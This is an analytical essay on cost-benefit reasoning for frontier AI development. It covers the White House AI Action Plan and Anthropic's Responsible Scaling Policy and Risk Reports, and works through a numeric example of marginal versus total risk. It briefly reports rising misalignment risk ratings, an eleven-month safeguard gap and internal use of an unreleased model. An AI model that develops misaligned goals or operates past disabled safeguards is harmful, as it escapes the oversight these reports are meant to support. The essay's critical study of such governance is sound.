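The White House's AI Action Plan mostly leaves its baseline, the alternative to its policy, implicit. The plan's introduction, reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), predicts that whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. Ford (2025), in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, describes the policy as a race with China, so the alternative is presumably a world where China leads. That alternative is reasonable to consider, and in *AI 2027* the fear of a rival two months behind is a major argument for continuing to use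 a dangerous system.

Some of the benefits come from having AI, and others only from having it first. American patients would benefit from a new cancer drug even if a Chinese company invented it. But a military lead helps Americans only if other countries don't have the same weapons, so one country's gain is largely another's loss. A catastrophe would kill people in both countries. An analyst who counts only Americans can include the whole value of the lead, but one who counts everyone should include much less of it.

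The White House plan recommends moving faster, so it needs some estimate of how much danger that adds, though a plan for federal agencies doesn't have to contain a full study of existential risk. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise need some estimate of what people would lose under the ban they propose.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic used to rely on limits set in advance. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks "below acceptable levels". A new version in February 2026 introduced Risk Reports, which the company must publish every three to six months. Under *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company must explain in each report whether the benefits justify the risks, and why.

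Anthropic made the change because the total danger depends on several companies. If one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a significant lead in highly capable AI and can't make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. The new policy requires the company to explain its reasoning about benefits, which a fixed limit would not. But it also lets the company decide what risk is acceptable after seeing its test results, which Koessler and colleagues wanted to avoid.

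GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Risk Reports cover both overall risk and marginal risk, which is the risk that one company's models add to what already exists. If industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly on the grounds that it adds little, it must also describe its competitors and the benefits of continuing. If this argument plays a major role in the decision, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

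Marginal risk, the risk that a company's choice adds, is the right measure for that choice if other companies would carry on regardless. But Koessler and colleagues warn that if companies use this measure, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects its competitors to do so. A company that counts only its marginal risk must also count only its marginal benefits.

In this invented example, the AI industry as a whole carries a 10% risk of catastrophe and would improve the future by 50% if all went well. Without one of the companies, the risk would fall to 8%, but the improvement would fall only to 49% because its competitors would make nearly all the same discoveries.

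Without the company: 0.92 × 1.49 = 1.37.

With the company: 0.90 × 1.50 = 1.35.

The company makes the expected future slightly worse. An analyst who compared the 2% risk it adds with the entire industry's 50% improvement would get 0.98 × 1.50 = 1.47 and wrongly conclude that the company makes the expected future 47% better.

### Anthropic's first Risk Report, question by question

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic concluded that the risks from its models were low and that its work to date passed a "societal cost-benefit test". The table applies the six questions to that conclusion.

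| Question | How Anthropic deals with it | Adequate? |
|---|---|---|
| What would happen otherwise? | It would lose its place among the leading developers, and with it much of its influence, but it doesn't estimate how the industry's total risk would change | Partly |
| Do the benefits come from the risky step? | It counts only what it adds to the rest of the industry, but includes benefits that existing models could provide | Partly |
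| Are the units comparable? | It grades risks in words and lists benefits as activities | No |
| Whose interests count? | It refers to society, without saying how much weight future generations get | No |
| What do people lose by waiting? | It gives no estimate | No |
| Is uncertainty treated alike? | It admits doubt about its effect on competitors, but supports the benefits with examples and the risk ratings with detailed tests | Partly |

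Anthropic says on its policy page that AI could speed up scientific discoveries and revolutionise healthcare. Its Risk Report sensibly doesn't take credit for all of this, since competitors would provide much of it. The report claims credit for more modest benefits, including discounts of 70–75% for nonprofits, tools for biologists, published safety techniques and advice to governments. More than 10,000 scientists had used Anthropic's connectors to research literature in the previous 28 days, which shows that scientists found the connectors useful but not how many discoveries resulted.

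Anthropic could offer discounts and research tools with the models it already has. Its argument for developing stronger ones depends more on influence. Anthropic thinks other companies are more likely to copy safety practices that have worked at a leading developer, and that building widely used models gives it more credibility with policymakers. This is plausible, but the benefit depends on whether competitors and governments follow its example.

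Anthropic also acknowledges that its success may speed up its competitors' progress. They can copy its models, learn from its methods and attract investors more easily because its products sell. Faster progress might increase the danger by leaving less time for safety research, or reduce it by keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian governments. The company says it isn't obvious which effect is larger. A large harmful effect could reverse the result of the cost-benefit test even if the rest of the report were right.

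A rating of "low" is also hard to compare with any benefit. If it meant a 0.01% chance that everyone dies, the expected loss would be about 800,000 lives, and if it meant 1%, about 82 million. Benefits large enough to justify the first risk might be far too small to justify the second.

Anthropic discusses benefits only briefly because it considers the risks low, and says that the benefits may become more important to its case if the risks rise. Its conclusion therefore depends heavily on the risk ratings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed the section on AI that automates research, where Anthropic had rated the catastrophic risk "very low". METR found that the report did not adequately support this rating and criticised the rigour of the argument. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* reached the same verdict. This weakens the cost-benefit conclusion,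 though it does not show that the risk was high.

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased system, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in ability. The report also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the company's safeguards, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes.

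The August report again has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's position, according to the contents thezvi lists in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Model 2 makes that section more important. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it has no current plans to release the model, so the public can benefit only indirectly, through the research or products Model 2 helps the company develop, while any danger from using it internally remains.

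Anthropic could make its test much easier to check by roughly estimating what the world would lose from a pause. Suppose a six-month pause at Anthropic would delay AI's benefits to the world by only one week, because competitors would keep working. Counting only lives, the pause would be worthwhile if six months of safety work lowered the total risk of extinction by more than about 0.015 percentage points, after allowing for whatever less careful competitors did in the meantime.
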